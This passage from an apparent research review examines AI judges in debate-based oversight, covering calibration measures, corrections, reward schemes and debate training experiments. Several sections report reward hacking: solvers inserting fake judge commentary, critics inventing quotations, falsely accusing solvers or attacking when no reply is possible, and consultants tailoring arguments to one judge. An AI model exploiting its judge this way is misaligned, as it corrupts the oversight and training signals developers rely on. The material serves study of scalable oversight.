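| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 63% | 35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 72% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 56% | 42 |
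| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36 | 51% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 50% | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 43% | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 53% | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 28% | 67 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 19% | 69 |

When calibration was measured from the judges' stated confidence, more accurate judges tended to be better calibrated (a rank correlation of 0.92). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were better calibrated than their accuracy would suggest.

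However, this agreement is little evidence that accurate judges are more confident in their correct verdicts than in their wrong ones. For all the judges except Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy and ECE add up to between 82 and 95. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, this sum is its average stated confidence. These judges therefore seem to have stated an average confidence of roughly 90 per cent, whether their accuracy was 77 per cent or 20 per cent. If a judge always states 90 per cent confidence, its ECE is lower the more accurate it is, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones.

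Repeated runs improved calibration for some judges and worsened it for others. DeepSeek-R1 and the two smaller models trained on its output became better calibrated, but Claude Sonnet 4's ECE nearly doubled while its accuracy stayed the same. GPT-4o was right half the time, and its figures imply that it gave the same verdict in about 97 per cent of runs. Its mistakes were mostly systematic, so repeated runs did not reveal them. Token probabilities were no better than repeated runs for GPT-4o, giving an ECE of 45 points.

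The lowest accuracies are puzzling, since a judge that guessed between two answers would be right about half the time. Tian and colleagues don't explain how a model could score 20 per cent. They may have counted unusable replies as wrong, which would also inflate the ECE. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 39 to 53 per cent when it no longer had to state its confidence, which suggests that the reply format affected at least some of the scores.

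Combining several models produced a better judge. A simple majority vote was right 80 per cent of the time, with an ECE of 11 points. Tian and colleagues also had one model read the other judges' verdicts and explanations before ruling, which helped only if that model could use the explanations. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy reached 86 per cent and the ECE fell to 6 points. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent and the ECE rose to 44 points. DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate than it had been alone.

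### Probes on a judge's activations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to eight judges. Each probe computes a credence as a weighted sum of the judge's activations in one layer at the last word of its output. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on thousands of verdicts with known outcomes. They then tested the probes on new questions of the same kinds and on two other sets, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench, which contains many chat questions.

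The table shows the lowest and highest ECE among the eight judges, in percentage points.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions like those used for fitting | 7–21 | 10–29 | 2–12 |
| JudgeBench | 11–26 | 10–28 | 5–14 |
| RewardBench | 1–8 | 3–25 | 7–19 |

On JudgeBench, the probes had the lowest ECE for seven of the eight judges and used about a tenth as much computation as repeated runs. On RewardBench, they did worse than stated confidence for all eight. Radharapu and colleagues say the probes were underconfident on such easy questions, while the judges' stated near-certainty happened to be accurate because they were nearly always right. They consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence. The verdicts with the highest probe credences were right more often than those with the highest stated confidence, but there were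 fewer of them.

Radharapu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions that Meta had trained to judge. The two were about equally well calibrated with a probe, though their accuracy differed.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

The ROC area measures whether confidence is lower on the wrong verdicts, which a low ECE does not show. Yona and colleagues reviewed published ROC areas for models answering factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and a third measured 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies.

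These values are well above 0.5 but too low for an overseer to remove most errors without also rechecking many correct verdicts. If a judge's confidence behaved like that of Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which had an area of 0.71, cutting its errors from 25 to 5 per cent would mean losing the same 52 per cent of its correct verdicts. Of 1,000 verdicts, the overseer would have to send 390 of the 750 correct ones and at least 200 of the 250 wrong ones to a more resource-intensive check, or about 600 in total.

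The range of 0.70 to 0.85 may not carry over to judges. A model recalling an obscure fact either has some trace of it or does not, and its confidence can reflect that. A debate judge reads two arguments, one of which a capable system has written to make a false answer convincing. The better the system is at this, the more confident the judge's mistakes will be. However, a judge with good evidence might separate right from wrong better than a model working from memory. A judge choosing between two answers is also right half the time when it guesses, so some of its correct verdicts will have low confidence however well it knows its own limits.

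The only figures here from models in a debate are lower. They come from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), in which models debated one another and then gave their own answers, without a separate judge. The area under the ROC curve for their confidence was 0.54 in the first round and 0.61 in the second. Answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for answers given with confidence in the sixties. A model's second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with its first-round confidence (0.69) than with whether its answer was right (0.10). Hearing the other side changed the models' confidence only a little, and improved it only slightly.

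### Whether a correction works on new questions

An overseer can correct a judge's overconfidence by relabelling its stated probabilities, for example by treating 99 per cent as 80 after reading judge B's record. But that correction is fitted to one set of questions. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether corrections fitted in one domain work in another.

Afrin and Shihab had a small language model answer 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and coding. The judges saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Eight judges were small open models, four were somewhat larger, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each judge, they fitted a correction to 24 answers in one domain and tested it on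 24 answers in another, which made 56 transfers per judge across the eight domains. Repeating the test for the eight small judges with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which replaces the odds the judge states with

odds^(1/T).

The number T is chosen to fit the record. For judge B it would be about 3.3, which turns odds of 99:1 into 4:1, or 80 per cent. Temperature scaling can make a judge more or less confident but always leaves 50 per cent where it is. Platt scaling is more flexible, replacing the odds with

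constant × odds^a,

where both the constant and a are fitted. The constant can raise or lower every credence, for example because most answers in the first domain were correct.

The table gives the averages for the eight small judges over 448 transfers. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction worsened the Brier score in the new domain.

| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
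| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling fitted in one domain did harm in a third of transfers to another, probably because its constant reflected the first domain's base rate. In a fifth of the fits, a was almost zero, so the corrected judge gave nearly the same credence to every answer. Like judge C, it was calibrated in the domain used for fitting but uninformative in every domain. Afrin and Shihab attribute these near-zero values to domains in which almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong.

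The Brier scores also show that the judges' probabilities contained little useful information for a correction to recover. The uncorrected judges scored 0.414, much worse than judge A's 0.25, and the best correction brought them only to 0.243. Their average ROC area was 0.61, and temperature scaling did not change it. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the weak judges' overconfidence.

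Stronger judges benefited less from a correction fitted in another domain, and it was more likely to make their scores worse. For the four larger open models, which started with a Brier score of 0.299, Platt scaling from another domain worsened the score on average and in 55 per cent of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the same method worsened the score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new domain improved it by 0.052. The Claude result comes from a single judge, and the estimates for all the judges are rough because each domain had only 40 questions. The 95 per cent interval for the 34 per cent harm rate runs from 18 to 48 per cent.

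Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in base rate between two domains was only weakly correlated with the harm from Platt scaling, so an overseer could not rely on it to predict when a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 with the second answering model. They also give an example in which half the answers are correct in both domains, so the base rates do not differ at all. In each domain, the judge says 75 per cent for half the answers and 25 per cent for the others. It is perfectly calibrated in the first domain. In the second, the answers it rates at 75 per cent are right only 25 per cent of the time, and those it rates at 25 per cent are right 75 per cent of the time, so its credences are off by 50 points.

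An overseer who has no correct answers from the new domain cannot rule this out. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no correction based only on correct answers from the old domain and the judge's credences in the new one can guarantee calibration. They devised a test that can prove a correction has failed, but in simulations with 1,024 labelled answers from each domain it detected only 13 per cent of failures. Fitting a new correction to 16 labelled answers was a far better use of effort.

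The audit varied the subject of the questions but did not sort them by difficulty, and its judges had a reference answer, which a debate judge would not have. Radharapu and colleagues' results are closer to the case of a judge tested on easy questions and used on hard ones. One of their judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for judging, had an ECE of 0.7 points on RewardBench when it stated its confidence, but 26 points on JudgeBench. An overseer who had tested it on RewardBench would have found almost nothing to correct, and any correction fitted there would have left its overconfidence on the harder questions nearly unchanged. A few hard questions with known answers would have exposed the problem, but overseers turn to debate mainly for questions whose answers they don't know.

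## The judge as a source of reward in training

A correction that makes a judge's confidence accurate on one set of questions may fail on the next. Training makes this problem worse because every round changes the arguments the judge reads. The judge's verdicts or credences go to an algorithm, rather than to a developer evaluating particular claims, and the algorithm makes the debaters more likely to argue in ways that earned more reward.

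When a judge supplies the reward in training, arguing for the true answer has to earn more reward on average than arguing for a false one. This has to remain true after training has found the most effective arguments for each side, so a good record against earlier arguments is not enough. Because judges make systematic errors, it also has to be true for each recognisable kind of question, not only overall.

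Calibration alone does little to make a judge reward honesty. Judge A always gives 50 per cent, so honest and dishonest debaters receive the same reward and training doesn't encourage honesty. The very cautious judge, which accepts 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, is far too harsh, but debaters still receive four times as much reward on average for true claims as for false ones.

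A judge that looks good before training can still fail once models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reasoned before ruling earned high ratings from another judge, used as the gold standard. The models had learned to produce adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in judges. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark.

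### Paying for credence or for a win

A developer can set a debater's reward to the judge's final credence in its answer, or to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The two rewards can encourage different behaviour. Suppose a debater faces a fixed opponent and chooses which answer to defend. On one kind of question, the case for the true answer is sound but hard to follow, and the judge always ends with 60 per cent credence in it. The case for the false answer has a hidden flaw, which the opponent finds half the time. On another kind, the case for the true answer rests on a decisive point that the judge grasps only half the time, while a vague case for the false answer always leaves the judge slightly in favour of it.

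| Kind of question | Answer defended | Judge's final credence in it | Average credence | Debates won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | True | 60% every time | 60% | 100% |
| Hidden flaw | False | 95% or 35%, equally often | 65% | 50% |
| Decisive point | True | 95% or 45%, equally often | 70% | 50% |
| Decisive point | False | 55% every time | 55% | 100% |

If the developer bases reward on the judge's credence, lying gets more reward than honesty on the hidden-flaw questions and less on the others. If the developer bases reward on wins, the opposite is true. In either case, the judge could still be well calibrated over its whole record, because these questions might be a small part of it.

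If the judge becomes overconfident, reporting 99 per cent whenever it would have reported more than 50 and 1 per cent whenever it would have reported less, then rewarding debaters with the judge's credence gives an average of 0.99 to the argument that always wins and 0.50 to the argument that wins half the time. This changes which strategy gets the highest reward on both kinds of question, for the better on the first and for the worse on the second, while the rewards for wins stay the same.

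More generally, miscalibration can't affect rewards for winning if it preserves the order of the judge's credences and doesn't move any of them across 50 per cent. It can still change which strategy gets the highest credence on average, but only when a strategy's results vary from debate to debate. If each strategy always produced its own fixed credence, the strategy with the higher credence would keep its lead.

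A third option is to use the logarithm of the judge's odds as the reward. If the judge's overconfidence is the kind that temperature scaling corrects, it multiplies every reward by the same factor and does not change the ranking of strategies. But log-odds reward near-certainty heavily. A credence of 60 per cent gives a reward of 0.4 and one of 99 per cent gives 4.6, so a debater may benefit from gambling on an argument that occasionally convinces the judge completely.

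These choices matter when the judge's response varies. If the judge reliably finds the lie more convincing than the truth and sides with it, all three schemes reward lying.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed measuring the incentive to be honest directly. They run a protocol twice on each question, with an AI agent arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. If p is the judge's probability for the true answer in the first run, and q is its probability for the false answer in the second, the agent score difference is

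log p − log q.

If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, since the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent. For such debates, using this difference as a measure amounts to scoring the judge's accuracy.

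For other protocols, accuracy can be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine one called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent they tried, chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so the judge would be equally accurate. But p and q are both 1, so the agent score difference is 0 and the agent would get the same reward if it started lying.

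In their experiment they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which puts the difference on a scale from −2 to 2. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, p averages out to the share of true answers it accepts and q to the share of false answers it accepts, so the score difference is twice Youden's J. The agent score difference therefore measures truth-tracking from the debater's side, because the gap between those two shares makes a verdict informative to its reader and also sets how much the debater gains by telling the truth.

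The study used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible, model-written wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The agents were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

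In the "judge alone" condition, the agent earns more if it agrees with what the judge already believes. A score of 1.24 corresponds to an average credence of 81 per cent in the correct answer, and the best debate score corresponds to 86 per cent. So most of the incentive to be honest came from the judge's own ability to solve easy problems. Consultancy removed much of that incentive, but a single argument with no exchange left it almost unchanged. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

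More capable debaters had higher agent score differences, in line with Khan and colleagues' result on persuasiveness. But the experimenters told the agents when to lie, so the scores reflect only the lies those models could produce on request. The scores are also averages, and a developer worried about rare, disastrous actions would want to know the worst cases.

### Whether debate gives better labels

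The coding and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a weak judge better labels for training. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, and how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, points |
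|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. The F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions but only 4 to 7 for correct ones, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

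Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. I would not put too much weight on that distinction, because many training algorithms reward each attempt relative to the others, which can make a rejected correct solution less likely.

A single critique produced the whole benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 at telling right solutions from wrong ones came within three points of the critic's own, so the judge's labels were about as good as the critic's. This critic was free to agree with the solution. The experiment didn't train any model on the labels, so it can't show what happens once a critic is trained to win.

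The choice of macro-F1 over accuracy was disputed. Elasky and colleagues defended it by pointing out that a judge that always agrees with a consultant who is right 60.8 per cent of the time is 60.8 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They said their Opus judge behaved this way in consultancy, but its reported macro-F1 was about 0.62, so it can't have always agreed with the consultant.

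A reader objected that macro-F1 is also biased, because it favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge that accepts half of the solutions gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90 per cent gets about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept solutions, debate could score higher without helping judges tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

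The reader was right about the metric, but the main result holds. In reply, the researchers calculated what random guessing would have scored. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 79 per cent of solutions after a debate and 86 per cent after a consultancy. Guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points. They also reanalysed the results with Youden's J, which is 0 for random guessing at any acceptance rate. It rose significantly in all three successful pairings, by 0.26 to 0.29 according to their balanced accuracy figures, and hardly changed in the other two.

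The benefit also depends on what debate is compared with. On mathematics problems added later, debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pairing, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.682. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. On these problems, debate seems only to have avoided the harm of hearing one side argue at length.

### Early training runs

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters. Versions of Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without reading the other's. The reward was the judge's log-odds for the debater's answer. At first it also included a score for general quality, which later proved unnecessary.

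Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, most likely because it learned to read arguments better. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent despite training on the same questions, so the improvement didn't come from learning to guess. Better debaters probably didn't cause it either, since their strength had no clear effect on accuracy. The judge could improve this way only because the experimenters had an answer key. The plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it while debaters trained on new tasks.

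Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed while they trained the debaters, but first they had to make a calibrated one. They wanted to use the judge's credence as the debaters' reward, and GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities clustered near the extremes. If the judge's credence is 99 per cent after either of two speeches, the reward doesn't indicate which was better. The judge also tended to agree with a lone consultant, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit and therefore a poor comparison.

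They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. The labels were the human judges' verdicts and confidence, including the roughly 10 per cent of verdicts that were wrong. They trained the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were better calibrated.

The debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each to the end. Each version's score was the judge's average final credence, and training made the debater more likely to produce the higher-scoring one. The researchers also tried rewards based on log credence and log-odds. Debaters trained on these won 41 and 42 per cent of debates against those trained on plain credence. All three did better than a debater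 trained only on which speech had scored higher, without the size of the difference.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants did not similarly improve the judge's accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. When GPT-4o was the judge, its preferences among the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what persuaded the original judge in particular.

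Debaters' refutations of each other did not explain the improvement. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent of the time after reading arguments for both sides from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as after two-turn debates.

In the consultancy results, the judge also appeared better calibrated after reinforcement training but was no better at telling true claims from false ones. Before training, it accepted only 36 per cent of the consultant's claims, though half were true. After training, it accepted about half, which matched the base rate.

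### Training runs in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested debate under much heavier training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's errors. A model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's strength attempted hard mathematics problems, and a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ruled eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share.

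Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake commentary from the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation persisted for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

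| Source of the reward | Solver's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is modest, and the statistical test for it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

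This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to write at length, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training leads to some hacking of this kind unless developers restrict the players. In another test, they told the judge not to reason and to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable, though the solver used it partly to argue back in capital letters.

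The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key, so its knowledge was not the main limit. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or too hard for it to change.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, and the critic came to dominate the debates. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, increasingly rejected correct solutions,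 and the same happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

The solver's accuracy kept rising anyway. Wells, Velja and colleagues suggest that a solver that expects to lose still does best by giving its best solution. A judge can apparently become much too harsh and still push the solver towards correct solutions, provided it rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones. However, its verdicts would be poor labels for other uses. The result comes from a single random seed, and the solver was already good at these problems.

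It isn't clear why the critic did so much more damage here than in the DeepMind experiment, because the models, the problems and the limits on the critic all differed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasise that their problems left both players more to learn. They also report that in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which imitated training by selecting the best of several drafts, adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate had failed altogether.

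In a small experiment with images, the opponent seemed mainly to prevent the agent from exploiting the judge, and added little information of its own. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge sees four of an image's 36 squares, and the agents choose which four. When the judge was frozen, the consultant's answers became less accurate the harder it optimised its choice of squares, on all six sets of images. Accuracy in debate held steady, but it was never more than 2.9 per cent above that of a consultant that did not optimise its choice. When the judge also trained on the squares the agents chose, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

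All of these training runs were research experiments. None of the publications describes a laboratory using debate to train a model for release.

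## How to assess a judge, with and without an answer key

A developer who relies on a judge's verdicts, or trains models on them, needs to know how good the judge is. With an answer key, the developer can find out by running a careful experiment. But people want debate mainly for questions that have no key, and for those the developer has to use indirect tests, each of which misses something.

### When the answers are known

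A sound experiment has four steps:

1. Make the claim true in half of the sessions. In a debate, also vary which answer comes first and which debater speaks first, so that neither position goes with the truth.
2. Ask the judge for a credence before it reads any arguments, and again afterwards.
3. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the ECE beside them.
4. Give an interval for every figure, treating each question, not each verdict, as one observation.

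Balancing which side is truthful exposes a judge that favours one position. Liu and colleagues' judges chose the first speaker 63 per cent of the time when that speaker was truthful and 59 per cent when it wasn't, a difference (Youden's J) of only 0.04. Overall accuracy alone couldn't distinguish a lean towards the first speaker from guessing, though the lean may have come from the particular stories.

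A balanced test set is sometimes too expensive to build. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for rare behaviour, such as safety violations, usually contain few examples of it. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 responses, including 83 violations. The first judge caught 76 per cent of the violations and correctly cleared 85 per cent of the other responses. The second caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. The second judge was more accurate (90 per cent against 85) but had a lower Youden's J (0.49 against 0.61).

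Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. Measuring with a judge multiplies the real difference between two models by J, so violation rates of 10 and 20 per cent would appear about 6 points apart with the first judge and 5 with the second. Someone who has to act on individual flags might prefer the second judge, whose flags have a likelihood ratio above 7, compared with about 5 for the first.

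The credence from before the arguments separates what the protocol contributed from what the judge already knew, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

Intervals matter most for the likelihood ratio. Suppose judge B's record comes from 100 true and 100 false claims, of which it accepted 80 and 20. The 95 per cent interval for each rate is about 8 points either way. For the ratio, the usual approximation works on its natural logarithm, which has a standard error of

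√[(1 − 0.8)/80 + (1 − 0.2)/20] = 0.206,

so the interval runs from 2.7 to 6.0. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of false claims the judge accepted, and it is larger for better judges. If the judge had accepted only 2 of the 100 false claims, the estimated ratio would be 40, with an interval from 10 to 158.

More verdicts on the same questions don't help much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 verdicts from language models on only 19 tasks, so they calculated their intervals using the task as the unit.

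### Why the ECE depends on bins and sample size

The ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance alone can push it above 0, even for a perfectly calibrated judge. Such a judge might give ten claims a credence of 5 per cent, ten a credence of 15 per cent, and so on up to 95. Of the ten claims at 45 per cent, four or five should be true, but three or six wouldn't be unusual. Gaps above and below don't cancel, because the ECE ignores their direction. On these 100 claims, the judge's ECE will be about 10 percentage points on average, although its true value is 0. With 1,000 claims the average falls to about 3 points, and with 10,000 to about 1.

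Wider bins reduce this noise, but they can hide miscalibration. Suppose a judge assigns a credence of 60 per cent to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 80 per cent to each of another 100, of which 60 are true. Its credence is off by 20 points in both groups. If the experimenter puts all 200 claims in a single bin from 50 to 100 per cent, the average credence is 70 per cent, 70 per cent of the claims are true, and the ECE is 0.

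*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), even with the best number of bins, the guaranteed limit on the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that limit takes eight times as many claims. To avoid some of these problems, *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model that predicts the outcome from the stated credence, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for a version of the measure based on squared gaps.

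A simple safeguard is to simulate outcomes from the judge's own credences many times and report the average simulated ECE next to the judge's actual ECE. If the judge's ECE is 11 points and the simulated average is 10, there is little evidence of miscalibration.

### Separating a judge's acuity from its leaning towards "yes"

A judge can accept more true claims simply by accepting more claims of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this leaning from the ability to tell true from false. In the theory, each claim makes a stronger or weaker impression of truth on the judge. The impressions from true claims and from false claims form two bell curves with the same spread, and the judge accepts any claim whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread, is d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion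 c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas. For a judge they become

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to accept claims, and a negative c that it leans towards "yes". (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but it isn't the share of true claims accepted.)

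| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| The very cautious judge | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Khan and colleagues' model judges in consultancy (estimated) | 94% | 86% | 0.47 | −1.32 |

Acceptances from judge B and from the very cautious judge have the same likelihood ratio of 4, but B has more acuity. The theory predicts that if B became strict enough to accept only 40 per cent of true claims, it would accept fewer than 3 per cent of false ones, for a ratio of about 15. The consultancy judges have some acuity, but they are so biased towards "yes" that their acceptances carry almost no information.

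A judge with low acuity needs more ability or better arguments, while a judge with a poor threshold may only need a new threshold. In an example from Chen and colleagues, five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. For each of those, the evidence included a review that exposed the error. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work.

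When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, checkers given the most detailed accounts rejected 60 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with 39 per cent when they had no account, and their accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent. They still caught at least 99 per cent of the errors, and d′ changed little (2.42 without an account, 2.68 with the most detailed). Chen and colleagues conclude that a shift in the checkers' threshold caused the whole loss of accuracy.

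Yet J fell from 0.60 to 0.40 over the same change, because J measures the verdicts the checkers gave, whereas d′ estimates how well they could separate right from wrong at any threshold. The estimate of d′ is also fragile here, because the formula gives an infinite d′ for a checker that catches every error. Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction, which makes the result depend partly on the number of trials.

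An overseer can correct a checker's threshold from outside only if the checker's reported confidence varies. Gemma 3 27B reported an average confidence of 76 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one, so the overseer could overrule its less confident rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B's averages were 94 and 95, too close together for the overseer to do the same.

The assumption of equal spreads can fail too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small language models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. Mistral separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama 3 did on a version of d′ adjusted for unequal spreads (1.97 against 1.39), but Llama 3 did better on the area under the ROC curve (0.77 against 0.71), which doesn't assume bell curves. Cacioli treats Mistral as the better discriminator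 but warns that Mistral's adjusted score is unreliable. The ROC area is the safer measure if a judge gives usable credences, and d′ is more useful if there are only verdicts.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A developer may want to know what share of an AI system's answers are true without checking them all. The share that a judge accepts is a biased estimate, because it includes some false answers and leaves out some true ones:

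acceptance rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-acceptance rate × (1 − true rate).

The false-acceptance rate is 1 minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate) / (sensitivity − false-acceptance rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges. Suppose a judge accepts 70 per cent of a system's answers, and a test with known answers shows that it accepts 90 per cent of true answers and 50 per cent of false ones. The share of the system's answers that are true is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

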